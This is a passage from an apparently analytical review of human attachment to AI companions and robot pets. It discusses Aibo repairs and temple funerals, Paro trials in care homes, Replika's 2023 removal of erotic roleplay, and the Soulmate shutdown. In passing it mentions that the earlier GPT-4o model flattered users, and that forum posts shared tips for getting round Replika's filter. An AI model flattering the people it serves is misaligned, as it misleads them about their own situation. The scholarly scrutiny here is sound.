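An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold companion and then letting them buy continued access with their own money. No published study appears to have done this. Kirk and colleagues asked only about hypothetical prices. Warmth made people in their trial more interested in future companionship, but those people may not be willing to pay for it.

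Payments can also continue after attachment has faded. Ayrin kept paying for ChatGPT for at least two months after she stopped using it regularly, which cost her $400 or more. Based on her payments, a company would have counted her among its most committed customers throughout.

### Whose money it is

The evidence shows that people spend money on companions, but no study shows that they would otherwise have spent it on family or friends, or given it to charity.

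In *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?*, an Appfigures article, Ariel (2025) calls Character.AI and similar apps "a real threat to dating apps". The evidence is that Character.AI's monthly revenue, after app store fees, passed $1 million in August 2025. To show a threat, Ariel would need evidence that people who pay for Character.AI spend less on dating apps or leave them. Muldoon and Parke argue that companions can substitute for human relationships, but they have no evidence about household budgets.

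Ayrin's case comes closest to showing a cost to someone else, because she and her husband were trying to save money. But she might have cut back on something else to pay for her subscription, and a single marriage is weak evidence about others.

Bank records could provide better evidence. With companion users' permission, researchers could check whether spending on gifts, restaurants and donations falls after the first subscription payment. A fall could still have another cause, such as a friend moving away. Offering a discount to randomly chosen users would help, because it would make them more likely to subscribe for a reason unrelated to their friends.

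Such a study would find almost nothing for the average person who pays for Talkie, because $5 over nine months is too little to deprive anyone. It would be more informative about people who spend $500 a year or more. Dana's friends lose nothing if she pays for her companion by cancelling a television service, but if she skips a monthly dinner with them instead, they lose her company as well as the money, and would probably mind losing her company more.

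## Robot pets: upkeep, repairs and funerals

A robot pet costs far more than a subscription to a companion app, and eventually it breaks. Its owner then has to decide how much to pay and how long to wait for a repair. The longest record of such decisions comes from owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, some of whom kept their robots working for years after Sony stopped repairing them.

### Aibo from 1999 to 2026

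Sony began selling its robot dog Aibo in June 1999 for 250,000 yen, or more than $2,000. The first 3,000 sold out in Japan in 20 minutes, and another 2,000 sold out in the United States in four days, according to *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」* (Norimatsu and Mohri, 2025), an article about what one firm has learned from repairing the robots. Sony had aimed Aibo at men in their thirties who liked technology, but women in their fifties and older bought it too. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, by the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021), describes how owners dressed their dogs and met friends to swap stories and watch the robots play.

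Sony's engineers wanted Aibo to seem alive and be fun to live with, so they made it unpredictable. They also programmed it to grow from infancy to adulthood in four stages, learning from its owner. They considered making it die as well, but decided this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, who later founded the repair firm A-Fun, thinks owners grew fond of Aibo because it was disobedient. The robots ignored commands at first and gradually began to behave as their owners expected, so owners felt as though they were bringing up a child.

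Sony sold more than 150,000 Aibos before business troubles led it to end production in 2006. It kept a repair service, the Aibo Clinic, open until March 2014. Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old in Tokyo, told Suzuki (2015), in *In Japan, robot dogs are for life*, that she had never thought there was a limit to her dog's life. Her Aibo stopped moving two months after the clinic closed. She emailed a former Sony engineer in the dog's voice, asking whether it had to die because it could not walk. He or she put her in touch with A-Fun, which took two months to fix the dog.

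Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, set up A-Fun to repair old electronics that manufacturers no longer serviced. When the first request to repair an Aibo arrived, nobody at the firm had built or repaired one, and they had no parts or plans. That repair took four months, according to *Remembering AIBO* (Satō, 2016). By 2016 the firm had repaired 400 Aibos.

Sony released a new Aibo in January 2018 and sold 20,000 in six months, but did not resume repairing the old models. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that publicity about his firm's funerals for old Aibos had helped persuade Sony to revive the robot. If he is right, people's devotion to the old Aibos helped bring about the new one, but he has an obvious reason to believe an account that credits his own firm.

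When Sony announced in June 2026 that it would stop selling its aibo robot dog in Japan, it promised to maintain repairs, parts and the online plans that store the dogs' memories. It also said that "the aibo business will continue", but didn't describe any new model. One fan wrote of being in a daze since the news and needing to take care that overthinking did not disrupt daily life, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026). Owners still have some reason to worry about future support, because Sony stopped repairing the first generation eight years after it ended production.

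### What owners pay and how long they wait

The 2018 Aibo cost $2,899 in the United States, including three years of its cloud plan, according to IT之家's *索尼宣布AI机器狗aibo ERS-1000将在日本停售* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. By 2026 the American price was above $3,000. Over those first three years, $2,899 is about $80 a month, nearly twice what Dana, the invented companion user, would pay for Kindroid with monthly extras. Over eight years, roughly as long as Mori had owned her dog by 2015, it is about $30 a month, not counting repairs and later subscriptions.

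The price of Sony's robot dog, aibo, is weak evidence of attachment, because people pay it before they have lived with the dog. Renewing a subscription or paying for repairs is better evidence. But some owners may renew for the features alone, since they need a "basic plan" subscription to use all the features of the dog's app, according to Sony's launch notes in The Tech Revolutionist's *Entertainment Robot "aibo" Announced* (2017). Gatebox, a Japanese company that makes a device housing a virtual character, has also charged people for living with its machine, through a "cohabitation fee" of around $13, according to Anthropology News.

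Sony also sells a care plan for its robot dog, aibo. The terms for organisations such as companies, *法人等のお客様向け aibo ケアサポート利用規約*, give customers who join when they buy the dog unlimited repairs and standard check-ups at half price, but these customers pay the full cost of delivery. The plan is a kind of insurance, so it appeals most to someone who expects to keep the dog for a long time.

Sony asks owners who send in an aibo for repair to enclose a medical questionnaire, with spaces for the dog's name, its symptoms and when they began. One sample symptom is that the joints have gone limp. A-Fun's staff also say "surgery" rather than "repair", and its customers complain of their dogs' "aching joints". People may be more willing to pay to treat a sick dog than to mend an appliance, which would give a company a reason to use this language. But under its general repair terms, the *aibo 修理規約*,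 Sony carries out repairs only where it judges them possible.

Owners also had to wait for repairs, which could take weeks or months because parts were so scarce. In early 2015, A-Fun had dozens of Aibos in for repair and more than 180 on its waiting list. These owners could probably have bought another Aibo instead, since people were selling old ones in internet auctions. Many who waited may have wanted their own dog back, like the bomb-disposal operators who turned down identical replacements for damaged robots.

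After repairing an Aibo with a scratched face, A-Fun replaced the face as a favour. The owner complained that this was not their child, and the firm quickly put the old face back. Norimatsu concluded that the scratches were part of the owner's history with the dog. Yet customers accept motors and other parts from strangers' Aibos, so a dog's visible features and its owner's memories may make it irreplaceable, rather than the parts inside it.

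Only a small minority of owners waited for repairs. By 2016, A-Fun had made 400 repairs, fewer than three for every thousand Aibos Sony had sold. Many of the other robots were abroad, still working or in a cupboard, and nobody knows how many were thrown away.

Newer Aibos may be harder to keep working. A Sony executive, Izumi Kawanishi, has suggested that the "essence" of the latest model is stored on the company's servers. A-Fun can rebuild an old Aibo with parts from others, but spare parts would not replace the online service if Sony closed it. Families who own Moxie, a children's robot that relied on its maker's servers, have already faced this problem.

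### The funerals at Kofukuji

Sony had stopped making parts, so A-Fun had to take them from other Aibos. It first bought old robots at auction. When people heard it needed parts, they began donating their broken dogs, which staff called "donor bodies". But the staff were reluctant to take apart robots that owners had treasured, and Norimatsu wanted to offer prayers for the robots first.

In January 2015 the firm held its first service at Kofukuji, a 450-year-old Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. Suzuki reports 19 dogs, while Satō reports 17. For the sixth service, in April 2018, Suzuki (2018) gives 114 in *Fido funeral*, while White and Katsuno give 109. By then A-Fun had held funerals for about 800 dogs.

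Owners often enclosed letters that gave the dog's name and described its life. One wrote, "I feel relieved to know there will be a prayer for my AIBO." Another asked A-Fun to help other Aibos and added, "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye." Each dog on the altar wore a tag showing which family it had belonged to and where it came from.

Daniel White attended the 2018 service as part of his fieldwork with Katsuno. The dogs stood on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing the priest, Bungen Oi, and about 50 people. Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, and moved along the row waving prayer beads to free the dogs' spirits from their bodies. He then read a prayer he had written about dynamite, radium and the history of cybernetics. He ended by asking that people's feelings reach Aibo and "the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno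 chose the word "seemingly" because the Japanese leaves open whether there is a spirit. A small humanoid robot, with two robot dogs assisting, recited the closing sutra.

A-Fun's employees then packed the dogs into boxes and sent them to the service centre for parts. Norimatsu told Suzuki that the firm never removes parts before the funeral. He sees the ceremony as returning each dog's soul to its owner, leaving a machine that his engineers can use. Aibos that still work well may go to a care home, a children's hospital or a new owner, who must promise not to resell them.

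Norimatsu writes that A-Fun held its thirteenth ceremony in the 2024 financial year, which in Japan ended in March 2025. He dates the first to January 2014, but this is probably a mistake, because the introduction to his article gives 2015, as do the journalists and anthropologists. A-Fun therefore held six ceremonies in the first three and a quarter years and about one a year after that. Possible reasons for the slowdown are that A-Fun was receiving fewer dogs or that the pandemic interrupted the ceremonies.

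### Grief, custom or a supply of parts

Letters like these suggest that some owners were grieving. But journalists chose which letters to quote, and owners who felt nothing had no reason to write. At the temple in 2018, A-Fun's staff outnumbered the owners, and *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) describes employees standing in for the dogs' families. Many owners are old and may live far away, so their absence does not prove they didn't care.

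The mood was also lighter than the word "funeral" suggests. White noticed soft smiles on people's faces, and Oi told Suzuki in 2015 that the mismatch between new technology and an old rite had thrilled him. At some services he set out pliers and circuit testers as offerings instead of the usual fruit. White and Katsuno argue that owners and priests enjoy treating the robot as alive while knowing it is a machine, and feel no need to decide which it is. A media consultant they interviewed said he thinks his possessions have spirits because he wants to think so. On this account, an owner can cry over her Aibo without being mistaken about what it is.

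Japanese custom partly explains the Aibo funerals. Temples have held memorials for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and memorials for dolls are common today. Hakkoden, a funeral company in Yao, near Osaka, received about 3,000 dolls and soft toys at its first yearly service more than two decades ago and 50,000 in 2024, according to SoraNews24's *Buddhist monks in Japan preparing to hold funeral service* (2025). The 2024 total is more than 60 times the number of Aibos that had passed through Kofukuji by 2018.

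Some of these services require little devotion. In a press release, the Osaka funeral company 吹公社 (Suikosha, 2026) reports taking in about 620 dolls at three halls that autumn. It charged non-members 500 yen a doll, and visitors could collect free vegetables and washing-up liquid. The company started the events for people who had no room for a doll but could not bear to throw it away. Someone who pays 500 yen for prayers over an old souvenir may feel only slightly uneasy about throwing it away. So an Aibo's funeral does not show how much its owner loved it, and the letters and long waits for repair are better evidence.

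Custom cannot fully explain this either, because people also form bonds with robots in countries without such memorials. Hsu argues in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity* that the services reflect general human psychology as well as Japanese attitudes. White and Katsuno are wary of explanations based on a timeless Japanese belief that objects have souls. They note that views of objects in Japan have always varied, and that some scholars link the growth of memorial services in the late twentieth century to temples' need for new income.

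The more cynical explanation is that the funerals were a way to get spare parts. "Dead" Aibos were A-Fun's only source of genuine parts, and it holds a service whenever it has collected about a hundred, timing that suits the firm's need for stock better than an individual owner's need to mourn. News coverage of the first service brought in more dogs for later ones. The temple also receives donations. Norimatsu and Oi both firmly deny that money is the motive, and owners were already donating robots before the first funeral, which gives the denials some support.

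Grief and the need for parts may depend on each other. Satō explains that Japanese memorials let the owner of a treasured object dispose of it without lingering attachment. An owner who felt nothing for her Aibo could sell it or throw it away without a priest, but one who loved it might leave it in a drawer forever, where A-Fun couldn't use it. A funeral helps her let it go, and the firm gets its motors. Norimatsu probably does respect the dogs, and showing that respect also helps the firm's business.

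Sony now offers owners a similar way to part with their robot dogs, but without a Buddhist service. In 2023 it began a foster programme for people who had "finished living with Aibo" and cancelled their cloud plan, according to PC Gamer's *Sony Japan is launching a 'foster care program' for its Aibo robot*. Sony repairs the donated dogs and places them in hospitals and other facilities. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the Sony official in charge said owners feel as though they are sending off their own child.

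None of this shows that owners gave less care to other people because they cared for an Aibo. The fieldwork and news reports describe what owners did for their robots, not how often they saw their families before and after buying one. There are some signs of extra contact, since owners met to watch their dogs play, shared advice on keeping them working after Sony's clinic closed, and donated dogs to help strangers keep theirs. But journalists and anthropologists can more easily find owners who join such groups than owners who stay at home with a robot and withdraw from other people.

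### Paro and other robots in elder care

Most people who are given robot pets in care homes and hospitals did not choose them. The best-studied robot is Paro, a furry baby seal that moves its head, makes real seal sounds and responds to touch and voices. Researchers have mainly tested whether Paro calms people with dementia. Care homes already measure symptoms and mood, so this is easier to study than whether Paro changes how much time people spend with others.

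In one of the more careful trials, Moyle and colleagues in Australia gave some residents Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week over ten weeks, while others got a plush toy or their usual care. Residents might enjoy holding anything soft, so only an advantage over the toy would show that the robotics helped. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review of such trials, lists greater reductions in daytime and nighttime steps and in daytime physical activity, all measured by armbands. Moving less could be good for someone who paces anxiously, but less so for someone who needs the exercise. These measurements also don't show whether anyone spent time talking with the residents.

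Many Paro sessions involve staff, which makes it hard to separate the robot's effect from theirs. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a nursing-home study in which trained nurses led group activities with Paro. Residents with severe dementia maintained their quality of life and used less psychiatric medication, but the nurses' attention could have contributed. The review also describes a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. That study's researchers recommended against using the robot with very agitated residents, although staff often want the most help with them.

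*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested Paro sessions meant to run without staff. The researchers randomly assigned six facilities to let residents use Paro by themselves either once or three times a week for a month, and 85 residents took part. With three sessions a week, a score for the burden on caregivers fell by 3.3 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 6.3. Residents' symptoms also seemed to improve, but that could have been chance. With only six facilities, a new manager or a flu outbreak at one of them could have affected the result.

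A lower burden score for staff doesn't show how their contact with residents changed. If a nurse spends less of her afternoon calming an upset resident, the score would fall whether she uses the time to chat with him or leaves him alone with the seal because he seems content.

*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) compares time with a robot to time with a person, which is closer to what families worry about. In the study, 45 hospital patients with dementia or delirium had two one-hour sessions with Paro, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. Pain and agitation fell with the robot, as the title states, but that is a reason to send a robot instead of a person only if the robot also does better than the visitor. Even then, the research assistant was a stranger, and a daughter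 might do the patient more good.

Many of the other trials are very small. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, includes one that compared 13 people with a robot to 13 with a dog, and another that analysed 13 people with Paro and 11 without. In groups that small, one resident's bad week can change the average. The people who rate residents' moods also usually know which residents have had the robot. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, a study of Paro, acknowledges that observers may be biased.

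Evidence about conversation comes mostly from staff. After Sony provided free Aibos to medical institutions, some staff said in a survey that long-stay patients had become more cheerful and talkative, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. A doctor at a hospital near Tokyo told the Associated Press that an Aibo helped to persuade reluctant children to be examined. These staff see their patients every day and would notice a change. But Sony helped to run the survey, nobody compared the patients with others who had no robot, and the more talkative patients may have been talking to the robot rather than to other people.

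Interviews with staff can show how a robot fits into a day, but they usually cover very few people. For *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility* (2016), Birks, Bodak and colleagues interviewed the three recreational therapists at one Australian home and asked them to log their sessions with the robotic seal Paro. All three had used Paro in their own work with residents, so their accounts cannot show what happens when a home has the seal but no therapist.

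Some ways of running a robot pet can require a person to be present. A-Fun has promoted refurbished Aibos for use in care, and a Japanese government-funded survey, AMED's *ロボット介護機器開発に関する調査*, lists two ways to run them. The dog can act on its own, or a therapist, who has to be in the room, can steer it by remote control in response to what the older person does. The listing recommends using both. A care home that only lets the dog act on its own saves staff time but loses the therapist's part in the activity.

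### Do robots excuse people from visiting?

Critics fear that robot pets will make it easier to neglect people in care homes. A son might visit his mother every Sunday partly because he hates to think of her sitting alone. If he knows she has a robot seal to stroke and talk to, he may feel less guilty about missing a week. A manager who is short of money may see that residents are content with their robots and decide not to replace an activities worker who leaves. The robots could make these absences easier to accept even if neither the son nor the manager believes that a robot is as good as a person.

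The usual reply is that the robot mostly fills hours when nobody would have come. At three in the morning, or for a resident who has outlived her family, the alternative to Paro is often no company at all. A robot can also give visitors something to do with a relative who can no longer follow a conversation, and it may give residents something to talk about with each other, as in the older people's community that Prescott and Robillard cite.

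Prescott and Robillard asked critics to explain how contact could fall. The story of the son and the manager does that, but it is not evidence that contact does fall. The study Prescott and Robillard cite shows that robots can bring residents together, but not that families keep visiting. The reply is most convincing for a resident who would otherwise be alone and least convincing for an understaffed home, where the relief Paro gives staff could help a manager cope with fewer of them.

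Researchers could test the objection with records that care homes already keep. They could offer robots to randomly chosen homes, then compare visitors' books and staff rotas with those of homes still waiting for robots. In a home with 40 residents who each get two visits a week, a 10% drop would mean 80 fewer visits over ten weeks. Families sometimes forget to sign in, but this would happen in both groups of homes.

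## Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023 as a natural experiment

In February 2023, Replika's developer gave users no warning before it removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature that let them flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. The companions kept their names, faces and chat histories, but many no longer returned their users' affection. This loss was harder to describe than the breakdown of an Aibo, which is obvious and which an owner can try to have repaired. Because the change reached users worldwide at about the same time, it gave researchers a natural experiment.

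### Seven weeks in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on the app. The company had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million, or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. According to De Freitas and colleagues, companions that used to respond to erotic messages in kind now replied, "let's change the subject".

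Tong interviewed some of the users for *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Reuters, March 2023). Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had been talking to a Replika called Lily Rose for three years and had designated her his wife in the app. After the change he called her "a shell of her former self". Another user, Andrew McCarroll, felt the company had "lobotomized" his companion. Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

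People disagree about why the company removed erotic roleplay. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the Italian order. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that the order had nothing to do with it and that she wanted to set safety standards, with "PG-13 romance" as the limit. She also said that Replika had never promised adult content. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, said the company had embraced such content after finding that it helped sell subscriptions, which Kuyda disputed. The disagreement matters little for the natural experiment. The comparison would be weaker if the company had acted because its users were already growing unhappy, but nobody suggests that it did.

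On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version, which included erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for some users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app was still banned there in September 2026, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

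### What users posted

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues published their study of these events, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. In earlier drafts, they analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people, written in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. One language model labelled each post positive, negative or neutral, and another labelled its main emotion.

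| | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of negative posts a day rose sixfold, but much of the increase came from people posting more. If the mix of posts had stayed the same, 374 posts a day would have included about 92 negative ones. So roughly 69 of the 118 extra negative posts a day reflect the greater volume, and 49 reflect a change of mood. People were posting more in reaction to the removal, but some of the extra posts could have come from people who rarely posted when things were going well.

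The share of posts that are negative is therefore a better guide to mood than the number. De Freitas and colleagues estimate that it rose by 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Forums might get gloomier every February, so the researchers also looked at the same period in 2022, when the share fell by 0.01. Subtracting one change from the other removes any seasonal pattern that the two years have in common:

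0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12

About 12 more posts in every 100 were negative than the previous year's pattern would predict. The researchers made the same comparison with a different Replika update, called Ask Replika, after which the negative share fell by 0.04. The difference of 0.15 between the two updates suggests that users don't simply complain whenever the app changes. Both calculations assume that, without the removal, the mood in February 2023 would have changed as it did in the comparison period. Nobody can check this, but an unrelated event could have caused such a jump only if it happened in the same few days.

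The size of the jump is less certain. The daily averages in the table imply a rise from about 25% to 38%, while Boles reports that the published study found a rise from 13% to 38%. The published study compares the 30 days before and after the update, so both starting figures cover nearly the same days in January. They probably differ because of how the researchers chose or labelled the posts.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 of the posts that the model had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the person's Replika and only 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. The model was therefore wrong or overconfident about a third of the time. Posts labelled as joyful also became more common, but many were jokes mocking the altered companions, tips for getting round the filter or fond memories.

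Users mentioned refunds about five times as often as mental health. Someone who paid for a year and then lost the feature she wanted has an ordinary consumer complaint, and she could be furious without being attached to her companion. Other users were grieving. One compared their crying to how they cried after "the love of my life" died almost 18 years earlier. The removal took away a product feature and changed a companion at the same time, so a count of negative posts mixes consumer anger with grief.

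It is also hard to tell how long the reaction lasted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbots and relationships, says the rise in negative posts lasted nearly a month. But the drafts' data stop at the end of February, less than four weeks after the update, so users may have stayed upset for much longer.

### Posts about mental health

The rise from 4 posts to 63 came from a search for phrases such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Such phrases can express real distress or be figures of speech, and a post doesn't show how its writer was doing a month earlier. De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, and found that 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. In 32 of the 100, the writers blamed changes in the Replika, and in 24 they blamed its loss.

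Boles reports a much higher figure from the published study, in which about 20% of the Replika posts that expressed loss also mentioned mental health. The 0.65% is instead a share of all posts after the update, including jokes and technical questions.

Neither figure is a rate of illness, and De Freitas told Boles that the study captures the language people use, not clinical assessments. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on changed and lost companions, finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder. Still, some posts were alarming. One user credited Replika with helping after a suicide attempt and feared not getting over its loss. A company that changes its product overnight has no way of knowing how many of its users are in a similar position.

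### The comparison with GPT-5

The published study also covers August 2025, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5, a model that reportedly flattered people less and seemed colder. Some users campaigned to get the older GPT-4o back. The two analyses together include 54,861 Reddit posts. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% after the ChatGPT update, an increase of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 points for Replika. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed loss mentioned mental health, compared with 20% for Replika.

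Boles links the stronger reaction at Replika to the app's focus on intimate relationships. That is plausible, but the events also differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users had no warning. Replika also began refusing something people had paid for, and a companion's refusal of sex can feel like a personal rejection in a way that a cooler tone does not. Many members of a ChatGPT forum use it for work and never had a relationship with it to lose. The comparison shows that a general-purpose assistant can provoke this kind of backlash, but not how much of the difference comes from attachment.

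The differences between people within each forum are more informative. De Freitas reports that for both products, people who wrote about being attached to the chatbot showed more signs of poor mental health and more longing for the old version, as attachment theory would predict. This suggests they were reacting to the loss of a relationship rather than to a worse product. But this is still a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to become attached. De Freitas acknowledged to Boles that these users might, for example, have fewer offline friends.

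### How close users felt and what they expected to mourn

Two surveys tried to measure the bond between users and their companions. In one, De Freitas and colleagues had 101 Replika users rate how close they felt to their companion, to brands and apps, and to people ranging from strangers to relatives. As noted earlier, only close family rivalled the companion.

In the other study, 120 users imagined losing their companion, a pet, and favourite products such as a car, an app, a voice assistant and a video game character, and rated how much they would mourn each from 0 to 100. The companion averaged 64, below the pet at 75 but above all the other products.

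The researchers also asked how disappointed people would be, and the companion did not stand out on that question. Someone whose car is stolen may be as disappointed as someone whose companion disappears. A difference in mourning but not in disappointment suggests that users were not just saying how much they liked the app.

The drafts conclude that people are forming "human-level" relationships with AI companions, but the mourning survey doesn't test this because it didn't ask how much users would mourn a person. The AI companion's score of 64 can be compared with a pet's 75, but not with a score for a friend or sister. The conclusion therefore has to rest on the ratings of closeness, and a user may well feel closer to a companion she talks to every night than to a friend whose death would hurt her more.

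Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, which attract devoted users. Replika told Reuters in 2023 that it had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid. The 3,784 people who wrote the forum posts were about two in every thousand. The rest may have been upset in private or never have used the feature, and some had probably stopped opening the app.

People's grief may also differ from what they predicted. The forum posts record reactions to a real loss, but they don't rate grief out of 100, so they can't confirm that 64 was a good forecast. The best check would be to ask people to predict their grief, then ask the same people to rate it after an update.

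### When a companion stops being the same one

An Aibo owner who wanted the old scratched face back cared about that particular dog and its history. Replika's users lost nothing comparable, and *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) stresses that the app and the companion's account remained accessible throughout. Many users still felt that their companion had gone. De Freitas and colleagues explain this as identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual after a change.

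The idea comes from research on how people judge each other. In one study, the psychologists Strohminger and Nichols described a pill that permanently changes one aspect of someone's mind. Participants were most likely to say that the pill had turned the person into someone else if it changed the person's morality, followed by personality, memories, desires and perception. Relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases made similar judgements. Patients seemed least like the person they had known when the disease damaged their moral traits, which most affect how someone treats other people.

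Replika's update kept the stored facts about users but made the chatbot treat users less warmly. Ayrin had nearly the opposite problem with Leo, her ChatGPT boyfriend. Each new version of Leo had gaps in its memory, but she could restore his character. The gaps grieved her, so memory clearly matters. Still, she carried on through about 20 versions, while Butterworth found his Replika changed beyond recognition after one update.

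Family researchers use the term ambiguous loss for mourning someone who is still there, as people can when a partner has dementia. There is no funeral, friends may not see that anything has happened, and an occasional good day raises hopes again. Butterworth described a very similar experience. He sometimes caught glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she grew cold again, which he attributed to code changes, and he didn't know how to tell the people around him that he was grieving. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) also points out that users get no closure when an update, a safety measure or a shutdown ends such a relationship, and that they report grief comparable to losing a person.

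The researchers also surveyed Replika users shortly after the removal. Those who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. But the forums were more negative then than they had ever been, and users who read there that their companions had been lobotomised may have learned to describe the change that way. The distress could also have come first and led users to conclude that their companion was gone.

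### Offering the old companion back

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a change in a companion can cause these reactions in experiments that asked people to imagine an update. One included 320 users of companion apps, most of whom saw their companion as a friend and did not pay for it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to imagine that the companion was the same as before or that it had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. They also told half of each group that the company would let users return to the original. The table shows how much people expected to mourn, out of 100.

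| | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

When users could not return to the old version, the companion's coldness raised expected mourning by 42 points. Offering the old version reduced expected mourning for a cold companion by 12 points, but most of it remained. Participants may have doubted that the restored companion would be quite the same, or expected the company to change it again.

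The offer made people slightly more upset when nothing had changed. The researchers suggest it made them suspect a hidden difference. If so, offering an undo button with every small update might worry people who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

De Freitas and colleagues had planned to test whether the offer eases the grief of people who already believe their companion is gone. The data better fit another explanation, that the offer makes people less likely to believe this in the first place. The researchers adopted that explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

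In another experiment, 302 users imagined an improvement to their companion. Some read that it had become much better at understanding language. Others read that it could now talk with more than 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them, an idea borrowed from the film *Her*. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

People told that their companion's language had improved scored 46 out of 100 on identity discontinuity, and those told that it had other lovers scored 57, compared with 18 for people whose companion had not changed. Expected mourning was 14 with no change, 21 with better language and 40 with other lovers. So a companion can seem like a different individual without its user minding very much. People expected to mourn most when the change damaged their own relationship with the companion, which identity discontinuity alone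 does not explain.

Unlike the Replika event, these experiments used random assignment, and they recruited people outside the Replika forums. But they measured responses to a sentence or two about an imaginary update. Participants can easily guess what the researchers expect when they are told that their companion now rejects them and then asked whether they would mourn it. The forum posts have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds of evidence indicate that coldness from a companion can feel like a loss, which makes the case stronger than either would alone.

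In a further experiment, paying subscribers mourned more than non-subscribers when they felt that a companion's identity had changed. The researchers treat a subscription as an investment in the relationship, because couples who have invested more in each other are more distressed by a breakup. But people who are already more attached are more likely to pay, so the subscription may reflect their attachment rather than cause the extra grief.

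### Staying, leaving and turning to other people

The removal suddenly tested users' loyalty, because anyone unhappy with the new Replika could leave. *After the lights go out* reports that some users adapted to the changed companion or explored other options, while some tried to rebuild the old one on a rival service. A user who recreates a companion on another company's app is loyal to the companion rather than to the company that made it. Staying is harder to interpret, because a user might stay out of love, habit or hope that the old version would return.

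The restoration of 24 March could have been a second natural experiment. If losing the old companion caused the distress, getting it back should have relieved that distress, at least for users who accepted the offer. But the posts analysed in the drafts end in February and those in the published study end in early March, too early to test this. Moderators of the main Replika forums later stopped allowing researchers to post studies there because so many had asked.

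No one used the event to test displacement either. If companions take time from friends and partners, users should have spent more time with those people after their companions became less affectionate. Researchers could have asked users each week how often they saw other people. Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, since people may also seek out friends because they are upset.

Butterworth's case was complicated, because losing Lily Rose brought him closer to another person, but not to his wife. He had turned to the chatbot partly as an outlet that did not involve going outside the marriage, and his wife allowed it because she didn't take it seriously. While trying to find out what had happened to Lily Rose, he met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot. They began texting and roleplaying together, she as a wolf and he as a bear.

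## When a service closes: Soulmate, Moxie and China's rules of July 2026

Some of the people who left Replika after it removed erotic roleplay moved to a rival app called Soulmate. Its developer shut it down months later, so they lost a companion for the second time. Replika's users had argued about whether their companion was still the same one, but Soulmate's users knew theirs was about to disappear and had to decide whether to let it go or rebuild it somewhere else.

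### The last days of Soulmate

Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Some answered while their companions were still running, so users had at least a few days' notice. Most described the loss as a death, either literally or metaphorically. Many planned for the end with their companions, and most coped by recording the companion's persona to recreate it on another service.

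People who felt little had less reason to answer such questions, so "most" may not be true of Soulmate's users overall. Even among those who answered, a few were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks works. Many turned to online forums for support from other people with AI companions. Banks warned that if nobody recognises these losses as legitimate, people may go through deep grief without support.

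Futurism describes two users who made opposite choices. One, known as Coyote, asked her companion Allur whether she should replicate it elsewhere, and the chatbot told her not to. The day before the app closed, she mourned Allur with a spiritual ritual she had made up. Mike Hepp, whose wife knew about his companion Sam, began asking Sam questions when he heard about the closure and used the answers to build an imitation of Sam on another app.

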